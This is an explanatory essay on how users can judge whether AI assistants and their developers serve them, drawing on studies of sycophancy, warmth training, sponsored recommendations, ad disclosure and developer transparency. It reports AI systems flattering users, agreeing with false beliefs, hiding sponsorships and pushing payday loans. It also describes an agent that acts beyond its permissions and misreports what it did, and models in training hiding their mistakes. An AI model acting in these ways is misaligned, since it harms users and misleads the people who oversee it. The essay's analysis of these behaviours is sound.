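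Both experiments compared an assistant that agreed with one that disagreed, and neither included a neutral assistant, so some of the difference in trust may come from people disliking the critical version. Someone who had done nothing wrong would have good reason to distrust an assistant that kept calling her behaviour unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues report that people often read replies intended to be neutral as approval, which makes a neutral version hard to write. But an assistant that asked what the other person had said, and only then gave an opinion, might have been trusted more than either version. The differences in trust were also modest, at less than half a point on a 0-to-7 scale in the live chat.

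In a third experiment, with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues presented the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI system. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but replies that agreed with them affected their view of the quarrel just as much. Users who say they distrust AI may therefore still be influenced by its approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that over time sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. A user who values her friendships could then be worse off because of an assistant she enjoys using.

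Ordinary training could make this worse. Developers adjust their models using people's ratings of replies, and Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Training on such ratings would make agreement more common, even if no one at the company wanted a sycophantic assistant. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, though their experiments did not test it.

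### Models trained to be warm

Training an assistant to sound friendly can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as how far a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the assistant's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

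On average, the warm versions gave about 7 more wrong answers per 100 questions than the originals. The gap grew to about 12 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one comforts him and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any further training would have reduced accuracy as much as training for warmth did. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies in a cold, direct style, and these versions were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm versions also gave shorter replies, but this explained little of the difference in accuracy.

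The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did noticeably worse on one of them. A user who relied on published scores would therefore have had no warning that the warm version was more likely to agree with her mistakes.

The researchers trained older models with a simple method that aimed only at warmth. A developer who also rewarded accuracy might avoid much of the loss. Still, the study shows that a friendly manner can make an assistant seem better aligned while making it worse at telling users what they need to know.

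In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined quarrels, making replies friendlier without changing their content had no reliable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the warmth study, training for a friendly style changed the content too. Users therefore have more reason to worry about the errors that may accompany a warm tone than about the tone itself.

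### What human-like design changes

Users may believe that an assistant acts in their interests because they have grown fond of it. Manzini and colleagues add that the assistant's role can also encourage this belief. Someone who uses a medical assistant may expect it to care about her health as a doctor should, although it has no professional duties. She may then tell it things she would otherwise keep private.

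In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined what people conclude about an assistant from a brief look at it. In July 2026, they showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. For some participants the panel only summarised the post, while for others it also included topic tags and a fact-check. About half of the panels had a short explanation of why the assistant produced its output. Participants then rated the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence, the three parts of trust in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model.

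The three-function panel made people think the assistant could do more things, but neither the panel nor the explanation reliably changed their trust in its ability, integrity or benevolence. The experiment may have missed small effects, because Mao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium ones. They also tested only one post, the vaccine post.

People who saw the assistant as more like a person also tended to rate it as more benevolent. They did not rate its ability or integrity reliably higher once the researchers controlled for how intelligent they thought it was. This is only a correlation, since people answered all the questions in one survey and the researchers did not vary how human the assistant seemed. Some people may have first decided that the assistant was benevolent and then described it as more like a person.

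On a seven-point scale, participants gave the assistant an average of 5.4 for ability, 4.8 for integrity and 4.1 for benevolence. They could judge its ability to some extent by reading the summary. They had almost no evidence of its benevolence, because the panel displayed text written in advance and gave no sign of whose interests it served, so an average near the midpoint of 4 seems sensible. A single question about trust would have hidden the difference between these ratings.

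Human-like design can also help, as when a friendly calculus tutor's encouragement keeps a teenager working. But if she writes, "I'm hopeless at this, I think the answer is 12", when the answer is 15, a tutor that comforts her by accepting 12 teaches her something false.

The developer could test for this before release by giving a friendly and a neutral version of the tutor the same wrong answers, with and without discouraged remarks from the student. If the friendly version corrected the errors just as often and students practised more with it, the friendliness would be helping them. A survey that asked only whether students liked the tutor could not distinguish that help from flattery.

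### Assistants that act

A user can read everything an assistant produces for her when it only gives advice, but when it acts for her, she doesn't see much of its work and often learns about it only from the assistant's own report.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex. In late September it shelved the release after internal tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, the model went ahead with tasks without asking for the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, and at times failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't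 quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Users might well like a persistent assistant because it finishes more of what they ask for. But if it finishes a task by ignoring a limit they set, it has given them the result they wanted and broken their instructions.

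For example, suppose the user in Chicago tells her assistant to find a flight, and to ask before paying or sharing her details. The best fare is open only to members of an airline's loyalty scheme, so the assistant enrols her, giving the airline her passport number. It then reports, "I found a flight for $740. Shall I book it?" It has asked before paying, and she has no reason to suspect that it has already shared her details.

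She could not have discovered this tendency by chatting with the assistant, because it could have said it would respect her limits and still enrolled her later. To see the failure, a tester has to give the assistant real or simulated tools and a task where breaking a limit would help, then compare the assistant's report with a separate record of what it did.

Using the assistant for a while might not reveal the problem either. The news reports don't say how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits. If an assistant did so on one task in 50, a user would have a 67% chance of seeing no violation in 20 tasks (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). That assumes she would notice every violation, which is unlikely if the assistant's reports leave some out.

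She can check some of the assistant's reports against other records, such as her card statement and emails from the airline. She can also set limits that hold even if it disobeys her, for example by giving it a card that can't spend more than $900. These measures would catch or prevent an unwanted payment, but they might not reveal that the assistant had sent her passport number to another company.

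This case shows why pleasant conversations are weak evidence about an assistant that can take actions. OpenAI found these problems in its own tests and withheld the model, so the case doesn't show how often assistants on sale exceed their limits.

### Checks a user can make

Users can do several simple checks on advice by changing what they give the assistant. This is probably more useful than just resolving to be sceptical, since people in Cheng and colleagues' third experiment trusted AI advice less but were still influenced by it as much. None of the experiments described here tested whether these checks lead users to better decisions.

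A user who has asked an assistant about a quarrel can check its answer by opening a new conversation and describing the same events in the first person as the other party. If the assistant takes the narrator's side both times, its support is no evidence of who was right.

Suppose the assistant sides with 51% of narrators who are in the wrong, as the models did on the Reddit quarrels, and with 95% of narrators who are in the right, a figure chosen for illustration. If exactly one party is in the wrong and the assistant's two replies are independent, it will side with both narrators in about 48% of quarrels (0.51 × 0.95). This percentage is the same whether the user was right or wrong, so contradictory verdicts give her no reason to think she was at fault.

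In another 49% of quarrels, the assistant favours the same person both times. Under these assumptions, that person is in the right about 95% of the time, so a consistent verdict is much stronger evidence than a single supportive one. In practice the evidence is weaker, because both replies come from the same model and may share its mistakes. The user also writes both accounts, so if she leaves out that she shouted first, the assistant can't consider it in either reply.

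A user can also test the assistant by hiding her own opinion. The man with the food truck could remove "Tell me this is a great idea" and ask for the plan's strengths and weaknesses, or say that a friend sent him the plan. Some evidence for this approach comes from the warmth study, where adding a wrong belief to a question made both the original models and the warm ones less accurate. If he asks both ways and the plan gets a much better review when he calls it his own, he has reason to discount the praise.

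Hiding an opinion takes more than leaving out one sentence. The assistant may remember from last week that the user is excited about the truck, so he needs a conversation without access to that memory. His wording may also reveal his opinion, for example if he describes the truck in loving detail and mentions the costs only briefly. Even if he asks neutrally, an assistant that knows nothing about winter sales may miss the problem.

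The user can also ask for the strongest case against her plan or her side of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so asking for the opposing case may bring up something she had overlooked. If the assistant tells a man planning a food truck that he needs a separate permit for each town, he can call the town hall to check.

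An assistant can argue against almost any plan when asked, so a persuasive objection doesn't show that the plan is bad. The plan may still be bad if the objection is weak, because the assistant may have missed the best argument. The user learns more from checking the objection's facts than from judging how convincing it sounds.

These checks are also less useful when the assistant's choices favour someone other than the user. If the user in Chicago asks for reasons not to book the $780 flight, the assistant may mention the stop in Newark. It probably won't mention a commission that affects the ranking, especially if the model's input doesn't include it.

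## Judging whether a developer's interests match the user's

The commission on a flight goes to a company, not to the assistant that recommended it. To judge whether an assistant listed a $780 flight first for a bad reason, a user in Chicago needs to know which companies earn money from her booking and what else they want from her.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and has aims of his own. For example, a homeowner who asks a plumber whether her boiler needs replacing has to rely on his judgment, and he earns more from a new boiler than from a repair. His knowledge would simply benefit her if he wanted only what was best for her, and even his wish to sell her a boiler would do little harm if she understood boilers.

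With an AI assistant, the agent in this economic sense is the company that develops it rather than the software, because it is the company that has aims. Manzini and colleagues point out that developers know far more than users about how an assistant works, what it optimises for and which safety checks they have run.

One standard solution is to pay the agent by results, as when a house seller gives an estate agent a share of the price. But this works only if the principal can see the result. The user in Chicago sees a flight that meets her conditions but doesn't see an equally good one for $720, so she can't penalise anyone for passing it over.

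### What companies want from users

Advertising creates the most direct conflict. A booking site that gets a 10% commission from a sponsor earns $130 when it sells the sponsor's $1,300 ticket, and nothing when it sells a rival's for $600. Companies also want ads that don't annoy people. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes research, co-authored by someone at Google, on how chatbots can time and embed ads without interrupting the flow of a conversation. Such ads are less annoying, but users may also find them harder to recognise.

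A company that sells ads can show more of them in a longer conversation, so it has a reason to keep people talking, and a sycophantic assistant may do that well. Conversations also reveal what people plan to buy and what worries them, and the company may profit from knowing much more than a user wants her assistant to know to book a flight. A company in a hurry to win users may also release a product before it has finished testing it.

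Other interests give companies reasons to serve their users well. A company with a reputation for bad advice loses customers, and subscribers can cancel. Courts can also make a company pay for its assistant's mistakes. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up.

These pressures work best on failures that customers can see. The Air Canada customer knew what the chatbot had promised and that the airline had refused to pay. Someone who overpays because of a hidden commission doesn't know it, so she doesn't cancel or sue.

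### The companies behind one assistant

A user may be dealing with several companies at once. One company makes the model. The deploying company, such as a travel site, gives the model hidden instructions called a system prompt. Tool providers run the services the assistant uses, such as flight searches and payments.

When a travel site offers an AI assistant, the model maker, the site and the search provider can each bias its recommendations. The model maker could train the model to prefer certain brands, and the site could instruct it to favour certain airlines. The search provider could leave out airlines that don't pay, so even an unbiased model would rank a biased list. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool servers that deliver ads through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside services.

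Manzini and colleagues call the difficulty of assigning responsibility here the problem of "many hands". It helps to ask what each company knew and could have changed. The travel site wrote the system prompt and knows about its commissions. The model maker may never hear of the commissions, but its training affects how readily the model follows such a prompt. The search provider may be the only one that knows which airlines are missing.

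### The flight experiments

In 2024, Manzini and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of an assistant that favours hotels and airlines that pay. Wu and colleagues have since tested a very similar case. They had 23 models from seven families recommend flights for a booking site. The system prompt listed airlines that paid the site a commission, with a suggestion but no requirement that the model prioritise them. The model then chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain the results.

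Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

The customer pays far more than she needed to and never learns what the site told the model to do. The model may be excused for following the site's instructions, since a human travel agent whose manager prefers certain airlines would probably sell more of their tickets too. But the large differences between models suggest that model makers have considerable influence over how their models handle such requests.

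Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth and the site's commission to see which affected the choice. They described it with the formula

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ,

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored flight and the other one, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The weight β reflects how much the user's costs matter to the choice, γ how much the commission matters, and α the model's leaning apart from both. With flights at $1,350 and $600, the term (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* is −1.5 for a user with $500 and about −0.004 for one with $200,000. A model that takes users' costs into account will therefore recommend the expensive flight mostly to the rich.

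Most models did respond to wealth. Even when they had to infer it from details in the request, they recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. They responded less consistently to the commission. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20%, or from $13.50 to $270 on a $1,350 ticket, changed them by only a few points. The bias came from the site's request, not the size of the payment, so the system prompt is the first place to look for it.

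In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stops, so a user who checked these details would have found nothing wrong. But on average, 65% of the replies that mentioned the alternative did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight less often than most models, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

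The worst results concerned payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, and then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, but the other nine did at least 60% of the time.

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in an average of 46.9% of trials, with a range of 17% to 81%. When they suggested a sponsored alternative to a flight the user had already chosen, they concealed the sponsorship 72% of the time.

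The models also promoted payday lenders to a user in distress in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues got these counts by searching the replies for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would have counted as promoting them. They read 30 replies and put this kind of error below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish such a low rate. Even if none of the 30 contained a warning, the true rate could be almost 10%, though most of the replies would still have promoted the lenders.

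Maier and colleagues then tested whether a user could get the models to stop recommending the sponsored flight. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and counted how often the models still recommended it.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
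| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. With the open-weight models, that instruction alone cut the rate to 2.4%, so the table may have added little. Most of the gain seems to come from giving the model a definite rule that doesn't allow it to favour a sponsor.

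A table also lets the user compare the options herself, a benefit these rates don't measure. If the user in Chicago asked for a table of every flight under $900, with prices, airlines and connection times, she would see the $720 flight next to the $780 one. But Maier and colleagues supplied both flights to the model, whereas a real search tool might omit airlines that don't pay. She could discover the omission only by looking elsewhere. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to limit the harm from sponsored assistants, but those sites often earn referral fees themselves.

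The rule is also harder to apply to other purchases. "Cheapest" works for two similar flights, but a user who wants a quiet hotel would have to describe what she means by quiet. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that someone in financial trouble may not be able to compare loans at all.

These experiments show how models respond when a company asks them to favour sponsors. They don't show how often companies ask, because the researchers wrote the system prompts and did not test any assistant as customers use it. Several of the models are old, and developers have since released successors to GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The exact rates also depend on how researchers classify replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same replies to the unaltered request, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the classifier. For the request for a table,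 the share was below 2% with all three.

### Whether users notice advertising in answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT. For two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked product mentions into its answers, and for half of that group it also displayed a small "Sponsored" link under the answers. About half of those shown the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. The chatbot advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant, and Tang and colleagues suspect that less frequent ads would be even harder to spot.

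In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

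| How people found their book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

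Showing sponsored books first made little difference to how often people chose them, but persuasion by a chatbot in conversation nearly tripled that rate compared with search. Users therefore have more reason to worry about what an assistant writes about a product than about where the product appears. Hiding the advertising made the chatbot less persuasive, so a company that does this loses some sales, but it still sells far more than it would by only ranking sponsored products first.

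Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, and choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Real sponsors may have worse or more expensive products, as in the flight experiments, in which case the same influence would harm users more.

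### What companies say about advertising

According to Maier and colleagues, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises what the main companies had said about advertising as of May.

| Product | Stated policy or feature, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads may appear below answers for eligible users of the Free and Go plans |
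| Google's AI Overviews (summaries in search results) | Ads may appear above, below and, in some markets, within the summaries |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads may appear in Copilot Search and Copilot Answers |
| Meta AI | Meta may use conversations to personalise ads across its platforms |
| Perplexity (an AI search engine) | Users can view product cards and buy products directly |
| Claude | No sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no unrequested product placements |

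Companies can change these policies, so a user who cares about one should check the current version. Salvi and colleagues note that companies have begun experimenting with sponsored content in chats, although such advertising had earlier been described as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

A policy also doesn't guarantee what a developer will do. A user can see an ad in a separate box below an answer, but can't tell whether the advertiser influenced the answer itself. An outsider could investigate by sending an assistant the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts to advertise. Because answers vary, a researcher would need about 1,400 from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in how often the assistant recommends the brand. Most users couldn't realistically collect that many, and even a clear rise might have another cause, such as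 an update to the model.

### Whether disclosure helps

In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, the labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose sponsored books. Given the size of the experiment, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to no reduction, so they don't show that labels are useless.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that what a disclosure reveals affects how much a chatbot persuades people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. It shifted participants' views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. Nearly all participants already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.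 When they also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and the order to conceal that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Judging by this experiment, such a notice will do little to protect users from sponsored recommendations. Telling them who pays and what the company asked the assistant to do seems more promising. But the experiment concerned politics rather than shopping, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

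A disclosure could also show the user what the sponsorship might cost her. If the notice reads "This airline pays us 8% of your fare, and another flight that meets your conditions costs $720," she can compare the two fares, whereas "Sponsored" leaves her to find the cheaper flight herself. She would still have to rely on the company's honesty, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

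### Whether paying removes the conflict

Paying for an assistant doesn't by itself remove the conflict of interest, though it may remove the ads. Users of ChatGPT's paid Go plan may still see ads, but OpenAI keeps its more expensive plans free of them.

A company can also earn money from both users and sellers. Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an assistant and spends $3,000 a year on travel. The company receives $240 a year from her subscription, and a secret 5% commission on her travel would add $150. It would risk losing her subscription only if she found out. Paying for the assistant also doesn't stop a separate search provider from taking commissions.

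Subscriptions also create a conflict of interest. The company pays for the computing behind every answer, so with a fixed monthly fee it makes more profit from a subscriber who asks less, or whose questions it sends to a cheaper model without saying so. The user might get advice that is free of sponsors' influence but less carefully worked out.

When a user chooses a flight with an assistant's help, it matters most whether anyone's income depends on which one she picks. A fee of $10 per booking, whatever the airline, would remove that reason to steer her, provided nobody else involved in the sale takes a commission. The company would still gain from getting her to book something.

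Advertising lets people who can't afford a subscription use the assistant, but Wu and colleagues reply that a version with ads may be worth much less to them. If it steers someone into overpaying by $60 once, she loses as much as three months of a $20-a-month subscription would have cost.

### Duties of loyalty

The law imposes a duty of loyalty on people such as trustees and lawyers. They must put a client's interests ahead of their own in the matter she has entrusted to them, and they may not profit from it without her informed consent. Legislators could place a similar duty on companies that offer assistants.

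Consumer law usually requires less than a duty of loyalty would. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Wu and colleagues explain that these can include presenting a ranking as objective without disclosing that it depends on payments. A travel site could meet this standard by disclosing its commission and still recommend the $780 flight. Under a duty of loyalty, it would have to recommend the $720 flight if that suited the user equally well, unless she had knowingly agreed to something else.

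Companies might obtain that agreement through terms of service that nobody reads, so the law would have to define consent. It would also have to specify which companies owe the duty. If only the travel site owed it, the search provider could keep leaving out airlines that don't pay.

Courts would struggle to enforce a general duty to serve the user's interests, because an assistant that recommends a more expensive flight may be serving a user who hates early mornings. Narrower duties are easier to apply, such as a ban on taking payment for a place in a ranking or on using travel details to target ads. Users would seldom notice a breach even of these, so a duty of loyalty would protect them only if companies had to keep their system prompts and commission records and someone had the power to inspect them.

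## What developers' own documents and conduct can show

Few users will see a company's commission records, but anyone can read what a company publishes and follow what it does. However, companies write their own documents, and a dishonest company can also publish well-written ones.

### Claims that someone could prove false

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, use the name "verifiable claims" for the kind of falsifiable statement that Manzini and colleagues want from developers. People can judge from evidence and arguments how likely such a claim is to be true. A travel company that promises "We test our assistant thoroughly" could instead write:

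> Before each update, our assistant books 1,000 test trips with at least one connection. A booking is wrong if it breaks any condition in the request. We release the update only if 30 or fewer are wrong, and we publish the number.

A consumer magazine could try booking 100 similar trips. If the assistant got only 3% wrong, the magazine would find ten or more errors in only about one such test in 1,000, so ten errors would be strong evidence against the 3% figure. The user in Chicago can't run 100 bookings herself, but she benefits if the company knows that somebody else might. The magazine still couldn't tell whether the company had released an update that failed the company's own test. An auditor with access to internal records would have to check that.

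By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. Brundage and colleagues object that principles don't bind anyone and that outsiders often can't easily tell whether a company follows them. They think codes with concrete standards of behaviour can do more to earn trust, because it is easier to show that a company has broken them. They compare AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind its safety rather than the manufacturer's publicity.

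A developer's claim can be precise and still not help users decide whether to trust an assistant. For example, "Our assistant answers within two seconds" is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether the assistant's ranking is honest. "Our managers care about our customers" matters more, but no test could settle it. Brundage and colleagues accept that people can't verify every important claim, and that developers also need good values and ways for people they harm to seek redress.

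### Cheap and costly signals

Manzini and colleagues call documentation a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof of it. Some signals are much stronger than others because an untrustworthy company would lose more by giving them than a trustworthy one would. A $10 million advertising campaign is expensive but a weak signal, because both companies would pay the same.

Suppose two travel companies each earn $10 per booking, and both offer customers $150 whenever their assistant gets a booking wrong. If one company's assistant is wrong 2% of the time, it pays out an average of $3 per booking and still makes a profit, while a company whose assistant is wrong 20% of the time pays out $30 and loses money. The company with the worse assistant can't keep the offer up for long, so the offer is evidence of a good assistant. A refund required by law also reduces what the user stands to lose,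 but it isn't evidence, because every company has to pay it. The offer also isn't evidence about faults that customers never notice, such as a hidden commission.

The strength of a signal depends on how often each kind of company gives it:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | trustworthy) / P(signal | untrustworthy).

Suppose a user thinks that half of all companies are trustworthy. If 95% of trustworthy companies and 95% of untrustworthy ones publish a page of principles, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and reading such a page leaves her estimate at 50%. If 20% of trustworthy companies open their payment records to outside inspectors, but only 5% of untrustworthy ones do, the ratio is 4, and a company that opens its records has an 80% chance of being trustworthy. For a company that keeps them closed, the chance falls only to 46%, because most trustworthy companies keep theirs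 closed too. She should therefore not count the lack of such a signal heavily against a small company that may be unable to afford it.

### What the main documents cover

| Document | What it claims | Who can check it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for model behaviour | How the developer wants its models to act | Anyone can try cases in conversation, but testing actions takes tools and records | How often the models break the rules |
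| System card | How a model performed in tests before release | Researchers, if they have the test and enough detail to repeat it | How the finished product performs after other companies adapt it |
| Safety framework | What precautions the developer will take against severe risks | Mostly staff, and outsiders whom the developer lets in | Everyday harms, such as a bad booking |
| Privacy terms | What data the developer collects, uses and keeps | Someone who can inspect the servers | What future versions of the terms will allow |
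| Incident report | What went wrong and what the developer changed | The victim, and investigators with access to logs | Incidents that nobody found or that the developer chose not to publish |

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's models, describes what OpenAI intends, but its models don't always comply. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that several instances of a model in training had put instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user.

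Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, which serve much the same purpose as system cards. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that developers across the industry reported many test results but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This matters because a model trained on the answers can score well on a test and still fail on new questions.

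Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The current version provides for published risk reports, with rules on redactions and outside review. Someone choosing an assistant for travel will find little in it about the problems they might face, but it is some evidence of how Anthropic manages risk in general.

Data covered by a developer's privacy terms may pass to other firms. In November 2025, OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, about a breach at an outside analytics company. OpenAI first said that the breach affected "API users", who connect their own software to its models. Three weeks later, it added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, including some who had written to its help centre. OpenAI said it had notified everyone affected at the same time, so the correction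 changed only the public account. Someone who relied on the first version would have wrongly concluded that no ChatGPT users were affected.

### How much companies disclose

The transparency index measures disclosure with 100 indicators, each describing information a developer could publish about building, testing or distributing its main model. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered information on the other six and also discussed the disclosures with companies, which could clarify or add to them.

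| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Changes to the index may explain part of this fall, because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The new companies can't explain all of it, because the six companies that Wan and colleagues had also scored in 2024 lost an average of 15.5 points, with losses ranging from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Some had clearly become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

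The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses. These customers can perhaps insist on documentation before signing a contract, whereas someone who downloads an app has to take what the company offers. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

A company could earn credit for openly describing a bad practice, so a high score isn't a sign of good conduct. The total is also a poor guide for the user in Chicago, because a third of the indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, which matter little when she books a flight. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, along with others that OpenAI didn't, but one of the two it left out was its policy on keeping and deleting data. If she is about to hand over her passport number, that indicator may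 matter more to her than the total.

Companies' promises can be as hard to score as their disclosures. In 2023, 15 leading AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House to make sure products were safe before release, secure their systems and earn the public's trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains that the commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time. A company could keep them all and still release a weaker travel assistant untested. "Earn public trust" is also a poor standard, since a company can win trust with a friendly interface. Anyone scoring companies from public information will also give the same mark to a company that kept a promise privately as to one that broke it.

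### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company defined levels of capability and the precautions each required, and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. Keeping this promise could put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it might have to stop while its rivals continued.

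In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) adds that the industry-wide agreement on risks that Anthropic had hoped for had not come about. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

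That argument may well be right. If one of five competing companies stops, its customers can move to the other four, and the danger remains. But people might have wanted a pledge mainly because of competition, and Anthropic withdrew it when competition grew. Anyone who had counted on the pledge lost its protection, whether or not the conditions for a pause ever arose.

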